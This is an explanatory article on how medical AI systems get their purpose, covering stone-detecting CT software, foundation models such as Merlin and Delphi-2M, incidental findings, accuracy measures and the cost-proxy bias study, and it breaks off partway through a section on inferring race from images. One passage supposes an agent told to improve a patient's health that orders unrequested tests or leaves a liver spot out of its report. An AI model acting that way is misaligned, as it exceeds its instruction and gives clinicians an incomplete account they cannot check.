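# Broad Objectives in Medical AI and the Findings Nobody Asked For

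## How medical AI is given a purpose

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that processes scans, health records and test results to produce something a clinician or researcher can use, such as a diagnosis, a forecast or a draft report. Most products on the market analyze images. *Merlin* (Blankemeier, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared 882 machine-learning devices by May 2024, 671 of them in radiology. Researchers also use such software to search large collections of patient data for patterns. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, listed detecting patterns that humans miss among AI's main strengths. They added that researchers had adopted the technology faster than clinics had, because regulators demand more of clinical products.

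For years, developers usually built a separate medical AI program for each job. Some newer systems have much broader aims, such as describing whatever is in a scan, and can produce diagnoses, predictions and scientific claims that no one requested. Whether anyone can check these results, and whether patients have meaningfully agreed to them, depends a good deal on how the system got its purpose. Developers set part of that purpose when they train the system, the maker sets part when it describes the product, and the user sets the rest with each request.

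### A scan for a kidney stone

A patient arrives at an emergency department with sudden pain in the flank. The doctor suspects a kidney stone and orders a CT scan (computed tomography, which builds a three-dimensional picture from X-ray slices) of the kidneys, ureters and bladder. The doctor is only looking for a stone, but the scan also shows the liver, the spine, the bases of the lungs and the large blood vessels of the abdomen.

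Dayraki, Anjum and colleagues (2026), in *Emergency CT KUB*, reviewed the ordinary radiology reports on 2,786 emergency CT scans for suspected urinary stones at one hospital in Qatar. In 1,531 of them, or 54.9%, radiologists had noted at least one abnormality unrelated to the suspected stone. Most were harmless. For 967 patients, the most serious was a finding such as a simple cyst, which needed no follow-up. Another 93 patients, or 3.3% of everyone scanned, had a major finding such as a suspected cancer or an aortic aneurysm, a dangerous widening of the body's main artery. The findings included 286 cases of calcified blood vessels, 254 bone lesions, 215 changes in the lungs and 187 liver lesions. Software can now examine the same images, and a hospital can run it to look only for stones or for many other abnormalities as well.

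### What training aims at

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. To train it, developers feed in an example, compare the output with the known answer, compute a penalty that grows with the error, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the penalty. They repeat this many thousands of times. The *training objective* is the quantity this procedure improves. For a yes-or-no question, a common penalty is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. If a scan contains a stone, the penalty is about 0.1 when the model gave that a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when it gave 0.1.

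A stone detector is the simplest case. Caglayan, Horsanali and colleagues (2022) studied one on the scans of 455 patients, 405 with stones and 50 without, in *Deep learning model-assisted detection of kidney stones on computed tomography*. *Enhancing renal stone detection through artificial intelligence models* describes one for ultrasound, trained on images in which people had marked the stones. Such a detector has no output for anything except stones, so it would not report a tumour that filled half the liver.

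Merlin, which Blankemeier and colleagues at Stanford built for abdominal CT scans, is a *foundation model*, meaning a model trained on large, varied data without a single task in mind and then used for many. The team trained it on 15,331 scans, along with the radiologists' reports and about 1.8 million diagnosis codes that the hospital already had on file. Training combined two objectives, cross-entropy on the codes and a matching task. The matching task adjusted the parameters so that the model's numerical summary of a scan was closer to the summary of its own report than to those of other patients' reports.

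Merlin's training targets were whatever radiologists had written down and whatever codes were in the record, rather than a list of findings drawn up in advance. *Astra* (2026), a paper on a different model that writes CT reports, counts this as an advantage of learning from reports, since hospitals already have them and marking images in detail is expensive.

The researchers then tested Merlin on 752 tasks. Without further training, it could match a scan to 692 groups of diagnosis codes. With further training, it could outline 20 organs, draft a report, and estimate which patients would develop any of six chronic diseases, including diabetes and osteoporosis, within five years. But the draft reports tended to leave out abnormalities, and one omitted gallstones that the human report had recorded. If such a model reports nothing about the liver, that is weak evidence that the liver is healthy.

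### What the maker states and what the user asks

A training objective is part of how developers build a model, while the *intended purpose*, which US law calls intended use, is what the maker says the product is for. One can be much broader than the other. In January 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared a product from the Israeli company Aidoc that reads CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis. Aidoc built it by fine-tuning a foundation model, or training it further, on images labelled for particular findings. The intended use names eleven findings, including appendicitis, pelvic fracture and "obstructive renal stone". It covers liver injury but not liver tumours. The software may only alert clinicians to suspicious scans so that they look at them sooner, and its stated use excludes diagnosis.

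Aidoc submitted four more findings, including large aortic aneurysm, to the FDA as a separate device from the same product line. A competitor, a2z Radiology, reached 26 findings on abdomen and pelvis scans across three devices. Imaging Technology News (2026) reported in *a2z Radiology Receives FDA Approval of a2z-Omni-Triage* that the findings of each device had their own definitions and performance testing. So a product can use a model with very general training and still be limited to a closed list of findings, even as that list grows long.

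The *instruction* is what a user asks for on a particular occasion. *A 3D foundation model unifying CT interpretation and segmentation* (2026) gives templates for such requests. In one, the user asks for "a full account of the findings" in the body parts they fill in; in another, the user asks about the size, shape and density of the organs. A user could also ask a general model about a single stone. That request would be narrower than one for a full account, but the model's training objective would be the same.

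An *agent* is an AI system that selects and carries out its own steps towards a goal, so the user hands over some of the choosing as well. A doctor might ask an agent to explain a patient's flank pain. The agent might retrieve earlier scans and run a stone detector. If the result is negative, it might run a second program to measure the aorta, then search the record for blood tests. The doctor never asked for the aorta to be measured. The agent decided to do that while working, so a written record of the doctor's request would not include it.

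### Unsought findings and the people who check them

An *unsought finding* is any output, about a person or about the world, that answers a question nobody asked the system. The stone scan could yield a remark about a spot on the liver or an estimate of the patient's risk of diabetes. If someone pooled thousands of such scans, they could also yield a general claim that some feature of the spine precedes a certain disease. Whether a finding is unsought depends on the question as well as the output. Blankemeier and colleagues set out to get five-year forecasts from Merlin, so those forecasts were sought, but the same forecast would be unsought if it reached a doctor who only wanted to know about a stone.

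An *incidental finding* is narrower. It is an unsought finding about a patient's health, made while looking for something else, such as the spot on the liver. Counting incidental findings requires first deciding what the scan was for, and researchers draw the line in different places. Dayraki and colleagues counted every abnormality unrelated to the suspected stone, including appendicitis, which might well explain the pain, and 163 stones in the opposite kidney. *Report-Documented Frequency and Spectrum of Incidental Findings on Emergency Abdominopelvic Computed Tomography* (Dhayihi, Abutaleb and colleagues, 2026) counted only what the consultant's report treated as unrelated to the reason for the scan, whatever that reason was. At least one such finding appeared in 138 of 705 emergency scans in a Saudi hospital, or 19.6%. Patients and reporting habits differ between hospitals, so definitions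 cannot account for the whole gap between 19.6% and 54.9%. But Dhayihi and colleagues cite published rates from about 13% to over 60% and attribute part of the spread to definitions.

People check medical AI in two ways. Under *direct oversight*, a competent person checks an output before anyone acts on it. Clinicians alerted by Aidoc's software must look at the full images themselves, and the preview image has a caption saying it is not for diagnosis. Harrison.ai says a radiologist reviews, edits and approves every draft from its report-drafting software, which the FDA has not cleared. According to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the drafts contained on average 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed, across 14 kinds of finding. This is a benefit, but it also means the radiologist must now judge findings that a radiologist working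 alone would have missed.

*Indirect oversight* works through approval, audit or monitoring. In Aidoc's case, this means FDA clearance before sale and the maker's continuing duties, such as controlling design changes and reporting harmful events. The FDA's reviewers judge the product from test results and do not see the scan of the patient with flank pain.

### Measuring accuracy

Both kinds of oversight rely on a handful of measures:

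- *Sensitivity* is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags.
- *Specificity* is the share of people without the condition whom the test leaves unflagged.
- *Prevalence* is the share of the tested group who have the condition.
- *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who have the condition.
- *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the condition than to a randomly chosen person without it; 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

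Aidoc tested its stone finding on 280 scans, 150 of which three senior radiologists judged to contain an obstructive stone. Sensitivity was 94% and specificity 96.9%, or 141 stones caught and 4 false alarms. The positive predictive value on those scans was therefore 141 out of 145, or 97%.

More than half of the scans in that test had a stone, however, and emergency departments may see a smaller share. *STONE Score as a Triage Tool to Guide Computed Tomography*, a small review from an English hospital trust, found ureteral stones in 24 of 81 patients scanned for them. At that prevalence, about 30%, the same sensitivity and specificity would still give a positive predictive value of 93%. The value would be much lower for a condition that only one scanned patient in a hundred has, even if the software detected it equally well. Among 1,000 patients, the software would flag 9 of the 10 who have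 the condition and 30 of the 990 who do not, so fewer than one flag in four would be right. Many of the most important findings on a stone scan are similarly rare. In the Qatar study, all the major findings combined came to 3.3% of patients.

AUC does not depend on prevalence, which makes it useful for comparing models but easy to overinterpret. It was 0.986 for Aidoc's stone finding, and Merlin's average over the 692 groups of diagnosis codes was 0.812. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2026), which funded part of the work, explained in *Automated CT scan analysis could fast-track clinical assessments* that this meant Merlin, given two scans, picked the one likelier to carry a particular code over 81% of the time. Results varied widely between groups. Merlin exceeded 0.9 for 102 of them and fell short of 0.85 for well over half, so a doctor who received one unrequested result could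 not tell from the average how far to trust it.

An AUC also doesn't show how readily the software should raise an alarm. Aidoc tested its stone detection at five settings. The most sensitive caught 96% of the stones with a specificity of 93.1%, while the strictest caught 88% and raised no false alarms.

Each of these figures is for a named condition. The radiologists in Aidoc's study could sort 280 scans because they knew they were looking for obstructive stones, and no one can build such a test for a finding that no one has thought of. Review is difficult for the same reason. A clinician who gets an alert for appendicitis knows where to look and what a false alarm would look like, but an unrequested forecast of diabetes may be based on nothing the clinician can see in the image. Consent is also a problem, because a patient who agrees to a scan for a stone has a stone in mind. Sparrow and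 Hatherley pointed out that AI increases how much others can learn from a person's data, and therefore how much that person has at stake in who gets access. Validation, review and consent all assume that someone has said what to look for, but this is specified only in the loosest terms when a system's purpose is to report anything abnormal or predict whatever happens next.

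## What makes an objective too wide

An objective can leave open what the system may output, how anyone would tell whether it succeeded, and what it may do along the way. An instruction to report anything abnormal leaves several of these open at once, but an objective can also leave open just one. For example, a doctor could tell an agent to establish, by any means available, whether a patient with flank pain has a stone. Only the means are open here, because the output is a yes or a no, and a stone that later passes would confirm a yes. The agent might go through ten years of records or request a second scan to get the answer.

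### Four instructions for one scan

A hospital could give software any of these instructions for the stone scan:

| Instruction | Outputs | Test of success | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find stones | Closed: stone or no stone | Stated: agreement with expert readers | Closed: read this scan |
| Check these 14 conditions | Closed: a longer list | Stated for each condition | Closed: read this scan |
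| Report anything abnormal | Open | Partly stated: "abnormal" has no agreed edge | Closed: read this scan |
| Improve this patient's health | Open | Unstated | Open: records, tests, treatment |

The list of fourteen conditions is barely wider than the request for stones, because someone can still define each condition, collect scans with and without it, and count the errors, as Aidoc did for its stone finding.

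Nobody can list in advance everything that "report anything abnormal" covers, and people disagree about what belongs on the list. Software that reported every harmless cyst would be accurate in one sense but also a nuisance, and the word "abnormal" doesn't make clear whether it should report them. The software is still limited in how it can pursue the objective, since it only reads the scan it has.

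An agent told to improve the patient's health has no clear limit on what it can do. It might recommend losing weight, propose a new prescription or order a biopsy of a spot on the liver. It might also leave the spot out of its report, because follow-up tests can do harm. Success could mean a longer life, less pain or fewer nights in hospital, and the best choice for the next month may not be the best for the next thirty years. A research agent told to find something interesting in a database also lacks limits on its actions, a definition of success and a time frame.

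Many wide objectives are harmless. One reasonable standard is that an objective is too wide for a particular use when the people relying on the output could not say beforehand what would count as a mistake. By that standard, "report anything abnormal" may be acceptable as a prompt for a radiologist who will read the whole scan anyway, but too wide for software that sends its findings straight to patients.

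### How next-event training creates unrequested abilities

Training objectives can be wide as well, and a very common one for health records is easy to write down. The model reads a patient's record as a sequence of events, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and test results, and gives a probability to everything that could come next. *The Taxonomies, Training, and Applications of Event Stream Modelling* (2026), a survey of such models, describes the full task as predicting the time, type and value of the next event. For the type alone, the loss on one patient's record is

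loss = −Σ log p(next event | history so far)

with one term for each event in the record. Each term is the same cross-entropy penalty that a stone detector incurs, except that there may be thousands of possible answers instead of two. The test of success is exact, and the possible outputs are a fixed vocabulary. What the developers leave open is the means, because they never say which facts about the patient the model should work out in order to predict well.

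Suppose that patients' records omit a trait such as heavy drinking. Half of the patients drink heavily, and the next event is liver disease for 20% of the heavy drinkers and 2% of the others. A model that can't tell the two groups apart does best by giving everyone a probability of 11%, and its average loss is 0.347. If earlier entries, such as injuries and stomach complaints, let the model sort patients correctly four times in five, the lowest achievable loss falls to 0.331. Perfect sorting would bring it down to 0.299. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, so it pushes the model towards sorting patients by whether they drink heavily, although nobody specified drinking as something to predict.

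The general reason is a rule of probability:

p(next event | history) = Σ p(trait | history) × p(next event | trait, history)

The sum runs over the possible values of the trait. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the left-hand side, so the best possible predictions depend on whatever the history reveals about the trait. A model that makes those predictions must change its outputs as though it had estimated the trait, even if it stores nothing labelled "drinker". Models that read images can pick up traits in a similar way.

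Encoding the trait brings no gain if the history contains no trace of it or if it doesn't affect later events. A small model may also use its parameters on more common patterns first.

Developers can then use the trained model to answer questions they did not train it to answer, including ones nobody had thought of when training finished. They sample a next event from its probabilities, add that event to the patient's history, and repeat until they have a simulated future. To estimate the patient's risk of a stroke or a second hospital admission, they generate many futures and calculate the fraction that contain that event.

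### Delphi-2M

*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a compact model of this kind, Delphi-2M, which has 2.2 million parameters. Its training data came from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a research cohort of about 500,000 British volunteers. Each record gives the age at which a person first received each diagnosis, along with sex, body mass, smoking and drinking. The model uses these records to forecast 1,256 diagnoses and death.

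Delphi-2M outputs a daily rate for every possible event. The probability that a given event comes next is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. A rate of one in 10,000 per day means a 3.6% chance within a year. The training loss combines the next-event penalty with a timing penalty. If λ is the sum of the rates and T is the wait until the next event, the timing penalty is λT − log λ, which is lowest when λ equals 1/T.

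Delphi-2M's average AUC was about 0.76 on 100,639 participants kept out of training. Shmatko and colleagues calculated AUC separately for each sex and within five-year age bands, so predicting more illness in older people did not raise the score. The average fell to 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead. The team also ran the unchanged model on the records of 1.93 million people in Denmark, where the average was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in the equivalent British test. Delphi-2M did about as well as established risk scores for cardiovascular disease and dementia. For diabetes, it did worse than a single blood marker, HbA1c, which doctors already use.

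Those averages can make any one forecast look more reliable than it is. When the team simulated people's lives from the age of 60, about 17% of the diagnoses in the first year were correct, compared with 12–13% for predictions from age and sex alone. Shmatko and colleagues note that chance strongly influences the forecasts and that any person's history is compatible with a range of outcomes.

The model also learned patterns that nobody had specified. It placed diagnosis codes from the same chapter of the international disease classification close together in its internal representation, although it had no information about chapters. The team left ethnicity and neighbourhood deprivation out of the training data, yet the predicted disease rates reproduced the differences between ethnic groups and between levels of deprivation. The remaining data therefore carried enough information about people's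 circumstances for the predictions to differ, though this doesn't show that Delphi-2M could identify a person's ethnicity.

UK Biobank combines hospital records, general practice records, registries and participants' own reports, and some of these sources are missing for some people. The model wasn't told which source a diagnosis came from. Even so, for diseases found only in hospital records, it predicted rates ten times higher, on average, in people whose history already contained other hospital diagnoses. For septicaemia, a severe blood infection, the predicted rate was eight times higher. Part of this difference must be real, since people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker, but Shmatko and colleagues attribute part of it to gaps in the data. Knowing whether someone's hospital records are in the database helps predict which diagnoses it will contain for them.

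Other limits of UK Biobank also affect the model. Nearly everyone joined between the ages of 40 and 70, so the data exclude people who died before they could enrol, which distorts the estimates of earlier mortality. Participants are whiter, wealthier and better educated than the British population, and there is little data on people over 80. The team also cautions against treating the links between diseases as causes that a doctor could act on.

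### Larger models and newer ones

Delphi-2M followed earlier models, including Foresight, which worked from clinical notes, and has had several successors. *TWICE* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions one called DT-Transformer, which applies the Delphi-2M design to 1.7 million patients in a Massachusetts health system. Another, in *Marrying Generative Model of Healthcare Events with Digital Twin of Social Determinants* (2026), had an AUC above 0.9 for predicting the next disease but an F1 score of only 18–20%. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, and is high only when both are high. A model can therefore rank the right disease near the top of a very long list and still usually pick the wrong one.

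HealthFormer, the model in *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (2026), covers body measurements and questionnaire answers. Its variables include daytime naps, satisfaction with family relationships and a paternal grandmother's country of birth. The developer of a single-disease model would have to explain why a grandmother's birthplace was included, but when the aim is to predict everything, any variable might help predict something.

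TWICE covers intensive care. Lyu and colleagues trained it on 127,332 patients, then simulated 50 futures for each test patient and used these to predict 19 outcomes, such as low blood pressure or new ventilation within a day. Its average AUC was 0.836, compared with 0.834 for the best of 144 conventional set-ups trained for these outcomes. TWICE was better at predicting events that change care within a day but worse at predicting death.

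Comet, which its developers have since renamed Curiosity, was trained on far more patients than any of these models. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) trained it on data from 118 million patients in a database run by Epic, a US company that sells health-record software. They tested it on 78 tasks without training it for any of them, and it equalled or beat specialised models on most. In predicting readmission within 30 days of leaving hospital, its AUC was 0.770, against 0.717 for the best specialised model. It did worse than the specialised models at predicting complications in patients with high cholesterol, and the team could not explain why.

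Waxler and colleagues also found that as the next-event loss fell during training, scores rose on nearly every clinical task they tracked, though tasks started to improve at different points. This is good evidence that these abilities come from the general objective. It also means that developers can't tell from the loss alone which abilities a model has, so they have to think of tasks and test the model on them.

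### Tasks described in plain language

Some researchers wanted this openness. In *Foundation models for generalist medical artificial intelligence*, Moor, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) proposed replacing single-purpose medical AI with models that can take on a new task when someone describes it in ordinary words, an ability they called "dynamic task specification". A doctor might ask how thick the gallbladder wall is on an ultrasound, or supply the histories of ten patients with a new infection and ask whether an eleventh patient has it. The model would accept any mix of images, text and test results, draw on formally represented medical knowledge, and explain its answers.

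Moor and colleagues saw that this would make validation harder, because nobody can anticipate every way a model might fail at tasks that users invent later. They suggested that the software warn users when a request goes beyond its approved uses. Such a warning requires a list of approved uses, so their proposal brings back some of the closed list they wanted to replace.

Much of what they described now exists in separate systems, including Merlin, the CT model with request templates and Harrison.ai's report-drafting software. Curiosity handles many questions from one set of simulated futures, but it uses coded events instead of conversation.

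Epic plans to build Curiosity into its record software in March 2027, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation*. Twenty healthcare organisations are working to validate it. Epic's Judy Faulkner said it could offer possible answers "even when there's no published study to review". Doctors would find an answer most useful in those cases, but they would also have the least evidence to check it against. In *Comet: a new medical intelligence for clinical and operational insights*, Epic promises to evaluate Curiosity case by case before it enters any daily workflow. Training left the model's purpose open, and these evaluations would narrow it one use at a time, as long as people kept to the uses that had passed.

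### A narrow target can still be wrong

A precise objective can still be unsafe. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The program was narrow on all three dimensions: it predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year, it produced one score from a fixed set of insurance data, and anyone could compare the score with the bills later.

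Obermeyer and colleagues compared the program's scores with the health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. The program, which did not use race as an input, predicted cost about equally accurately for both groups. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of illnesses, because they received less care. In a simulation that equalized health between the groups at the cut-off, the Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

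The program did what its makers trained it to do, but its target was a poor match for medical need. Obermeyer and colleagues then used the same method to train new versions on different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year. The choice of target nearly doubled Black patients' share of those who would get help, although every version predicted all the outcomes reasonably well.

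### Whether every wide objective needs a stand-in

Cost was a stand-in for need, and any model trained to improve health will need a stand-in too. Training minimizes a number calculated from data, and no database records health as a single number. Obermeyer and colleagues observe that there is "no single, precise way to measure it". Someone has to choose a quantity that the data do contain.

Next-event prediction doesn't avoid this problem, even though the developers don't choose one outcome. *Medical world models* (2026) points out that event records mix the course of disease with coding habits, access to care and clinicians' behaviour. The model predicts what somebody will record next. A patient who can't get an appointment generates fewer entries, much as the Black patients in the cost study generated lower bills. Waxler and colleagues acknowledge a related doubt about Curiosity. It flagged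 many patients weeks before their diagnosis, but the team didn't establish whether it had detected the disease early or picked up signs that a doctor was already looking for it.

Lyu and colleagues tested this directly by inserting a treatment into a patient's record and simulating what came next. TWICE reproduced the known side effects of drugs, and an inert drug barely changed its forecasts. But for the measurement that a treatment is meant to correct, the right treatment and its opposite moved the forecast in the same direction. Doctors give drugs that raise blood pressure to patients whose pressure is dangerously low, so those drugs appear alongside low pressure in the records. An agent that used such a model to choose treatments could choose badly even when the model's forecasts were good.

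Narrow objectives also rely on stand-ins, but their errors are easier to measure. Aidoc's test counted a stone as present when senior radiologists judged it to be there, and a later scan or an operation can show whether they were right. Obermeyer and colleagues could expose the problem with using cost as a stand-in because they could compare it with diagnoses and blood tests. Health as a whole is harder to check because every check is another partial measure, and the checks may disagree.

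Unlike a training objective, an instruction to improve a patient's health doesn't require an agent to calculate a score. The agent could first ask the patient what matters most and use the answer to decide which outcomes to favour. If it doesn't ask, it will still favour some outcomes over others, and it may not state which ones.

### Whether medicine's own goals are just as wide

Defenders of wide objectives can reply that medicine has always worked this way. Doctors have no formula for health, and radiologists reading a scan for stones report a suspicious liver lesion without being asked. Patients would be worse off if radiologists stopped doing this. This is a good argument against the view that width is a fault in itself.

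Leaving the objective open is harder to defend in software than in a doctor's practice. A doctor decides what "better" means for one patient at a time, and the patient can object, whereas a developer who picks a training target decides it for everyone in advance. By industry estimates, programs of the kind that Obermeyer and colleagues studied assessed about 200 million Americans a year, far more people than one doctor's odd interpretation of "better" could affect.

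Doctors won't necessarily correct the result. Those at the hospital could consider any patient above the 55th percentile of the risk score, and they had extra information from the medical record. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Random selection at the same scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have given 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected who enrolled, so the doctors weren't solely responsible, but their broader view of health did little to make up for the narrow target.

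Changing the target did help. The maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the maker replaced cost with an index that combined cost and health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They could do this because the original target was explicit and they had other measures to compare it with. If an agent told to improve health had favoured cheaper patients, an investigator would first have had to work out what it was treating as success.

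## Findings about a patient that nobody asked for

Software told to flag anything abnormal on the kidney stone scan might report a spot on the liver, a nodule at the base of a lung, a guess that the patient smokes and a five-year risk of diabetes. The patient came in for flank pain and asked about none of these. A doctor would have to handle each finding differently, because they differ in whether anyone can check them and what can be done next.

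### Four kinds of finding

| Kind | Example | Can a clinician confirm it by looking? | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible incidental finding | A spot on the liver | Partly: the spot is plain to see, but its nature may not be | Another scan, a biopsy or nothing |
| Secondary finding | A lung nodule, from a check the hospital adds to every stone scan | Usually | Follow-up that the hospital planned in advance |
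| Latent inference | The patient smokes | No | A question to the patient, or a direct test if one exists |
| Forecast | Diabetes within five years | No | Prevention or monitoring, if either helps |

Doctors may learn very little from seeing an incidental finding. *Can we revolutionize diagnostic imaging by keeping Pandora's box closed?* (Kwee, Yakar and colleagues, 2023) describes a 72-year-old woman who had a chest CT for respiratory symptoms. Her chest was clear, but the scan showed a dark spot in her liver. She then had five MRI scans, two biopsies and a nuclear medicine scan. Neither biopsy was conclusive, and her doctors concluded that the spot was benign only because it had not changed in three years.

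A *secondary finding* comes from an extra check that the hospital chose to add without a request from the patient or the ordering doctor. In *opportunistic screening*, a hospital deliberately checks existing scans for a condition that was not the reason for the scan. Because the check has a stated target, the hospital can measure its errors beforehand and decide who will deal with a positive result.

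Kwee and colleagues imagine a 60-year-old smoker who has a CT scan because of blood in the urine. The scan includes the lung bases, and the patient's smoking history meets the American Cancer Society's criteria for lung cancer screening. But the society also expects people to receive help with quitting, an explanation of the benefits and harms, and access to a centre experienced in lung screening, and nobody arranges these before a scan of the urinary tract.

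A *latent inference* is something a model can work out from data but a person can't see there. It concerns the patient's present condition, so another test can sometimes check it. *Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity*, published in August 2026, describes a model that estimates from a chest X-ray what share of a full breath a person can blow out in one second. A breathing test measures this directly, and doctors would have reason to use one because the model's accuracy varied between groups, particularly for Asian and younger patients.

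No test today can show that a *forecast* is right, because the event hasn't happened yet. A blood test could show whether a patient has diabetes now, but it can't confirm that they will develop it later. Developers can check forecasts by waiting to see what happens to many people, but even then the first results may mislead. *Clinical decision-making and secondary findings in systems medicine* (Fischer, Brothers and colleagues, 2016) describes the Riyadh Intensive Care Program, 1990s software that predicted which patients would die. Its developers found no false predictions of death, but other researchers found that the patient survived in as many as 41% of the cases where it predicted death. Acting on such a forecast can also hide its errors, because a patient will probably die once doctors withdraw treatment, even if the forecast was wrong.

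### How often human readers find something

Radiologists already come across visible incidental findings often. Kwee and colleagues cite a mean frequency of 23.6% from a systematic review of 44 studies published by the end of 2007. The mean was 31.1% for studies involving CT.

Those 44 studies counted very different things. One looked for unusual activity in the thyroid on 7,347 patients' scans and found it in 1.1%. Another counted a wide range of abnormalities in people with lung cancer and found at least one in 82%. The average across the studies, 23.6%, shows that incidental findings are common, but a hospital shouldn't expect that rate among its own patients.

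*Prevalence and outcomes of incidental imaging findings* (O'Sullivan, Muntinga and colleagues, 2018) drew on 20 systematic reviews, covering 240 studies and 627,073 patients, and separated the results by type of scan. Incidental findings appeared on 45% of chest CT scans, 22% of brain MRI scans and 2% of whole-body PET scans, which track a radioactive tracer. The nearest match to the stone scan was CT of the colon, where 38% of patients had a finding outside the colon, with a plausible range of 21% to 57%. Results also varied widely between studies for most other scans.

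Incidental findings can be more common than the condition the doctor was looking for. *Natural language processing of radiology reports for the detection of thromboembolic diseases* cites a study of 589 emergency chest scans for suspected blood clots in the lungs. The scans showed clots in 55 patients and incidental findings that needed follow-up in 141.

The chance that one of these findings is cancer depends heavily on the organ. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that about a quarter of incidental kidney lesions were malignant, compared with almost none in the adrenal glands, which sit just above the kidneys. A scan for kidney stones shows both organs, and software that labeled lesions in either one "abnormal" would not convey this difference in risk to the doctor.

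A cancer diagnosis doesn't prove that the finding was worth making, either. About 28% of incidental thyroid lesions were malignant in the same review, yet Kwee and colleagues report that many radiologists at their Dutch hospital deliberately ignore thyroid nodules on CT scans done for other reasons. Doctors know that they overdiagnose and overtreat low-risk thyroid cancer, some of which would never have harmed the patient. To learn which lesions are harmless, researchers would have to leave some alone, and Kwee and colleagues doubt that enough patients who knew about their lesion would agree.

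Most incidental findings have no clinical implications. *Management of patients with incidental findings in imaging tests* (2014) followed 474 patients who had one. Doctors investigated 63 of them further, and the finding had clinical implications for 25, or about one in nineteen of the original group.

### What changes when software reads every organ

Current standards already require radiologists to examine everything in the image, but software could make that search much more thorough. UK Biobank's imaging project gives some idea of the effect. The project tells participants that nobody will routinely check their research scans for disease, but if the radiographer operating the scanner happens to notice something that might be serious, a radiologist reviews it.

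To evaluate this policy, the project also had radiologists systematically review all the images from the first 1,000 participants. *The UK Biobank imaging enhancement of 100,000 participants* reports that the radiographers flagged 18 people with potentially serious findings and the radiologists flagged 179, but a higher proportion of the radiographers' flags proved serious. Both groups of readers were human, so software might produce different results.

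*Potentially serious incidental findings on brain and body magnetic resonance imaging* pooled studies of adults without symptoms and found a lower rate, 3.9%. Including findings of uncertain seriousness raised the rate to 12.8%. In the limited follow-up data, mostly from brain scans, only about a fifth of the people with a potentially serious finding eventually received a serious diagnosis.

Software also doesn't leave out findings as radiologists habitually do, unless developers design it to. A program trained to mark every abnormality would mark the thyroid nodules that the Dutch radiologists pass over. Each added check brings more false alarms, and patients often have several findings at once. Dhayihi and colleagues counted 255 findings among 138 affected patients. Kwee and colleagues are worried enough about the volume to propose using software to hide irrelevant organs from the radiologist.

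Fischer and colleagues expected the number of findings to keep growing as hospitals linked scans with genetic data, records and readings from patients' own devices. Hospitals can combine each new piece of data with the old ones, and researchers keep finding more combinations that predict something. A radiologist normally reads a scan once, but a hospital could run every new model over its whole archive. The patient with the kidney stone might then receive a finding years after the scan, even though the doctor answered the original question the same afternoon.

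### Traits in a photograph of the retina

The best-known early experiment on latent inference used photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, mostly at Google, trained models on images from 284,335 people. These came from UK Biobank and an American service that screens for diabetic eye disease. A journal published the work in 2018.

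The models were trained with each person's recorded traits as the right answers, then tested on 12,026 other UK Biobank participants and 999 other American patients. In the British group, their age estimates were off by an average of 3.26 years, compared with 7.06 years for guessing the group's mean age every time. The AUC was 0.97 for sex and 0.71 for current smoking. The models also predicted blood pressure better than a guess at the average, but they explained only 9% of the variation between patients in HbA1c, the blood marker for diabetes.

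The team also trained a model to predict heart attacks and other major cardiac events within five years. Its AUC was 0.70, close to the 0.72 of an established European risk calculator. Only 150 people in the test group had such an event, so both figures are imprecise.

Poplin and colleagues also trained smaller models that highlighted the parts of the image they relied on. Eye specialists reviewed the highlighted images without knowing which trait each model was predicting. The models for age, smoking and systolic blood pressure highlighted blood vessels, and the one for sex mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. For body mass index, the highlighting followed no clear anatomy. These maps show which areas the models relied on, but a doctor still can't tell a patient's sex by looking at the optic disc.

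Later results were not always as strong. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024) reports an AUC of just 0.65 for detecting high blood pressure from images of the retinal vessels alone.

### Self-reported race in X-rays and CT scans

Radiologists generally believed that they could not tell a patient's race from a medical image. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) tested whether models could. They defined race as a social and political category, not a biological one, and used patients' self-reported race. Their data included three chest X-ray collections covering about 209,000 patients and smaller sets of CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of hands and necks.

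The models had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT and 0.81 on mammograms. They also worked on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data. The team did not test abdominal CT, so the results don't show how well a model would do on a stone scan.

Gichoya and colleagues then tried to explain the result. If the models relied on a known difference between groups, that difference alone should predict race well, or removing it should make the predictions much less accurate.

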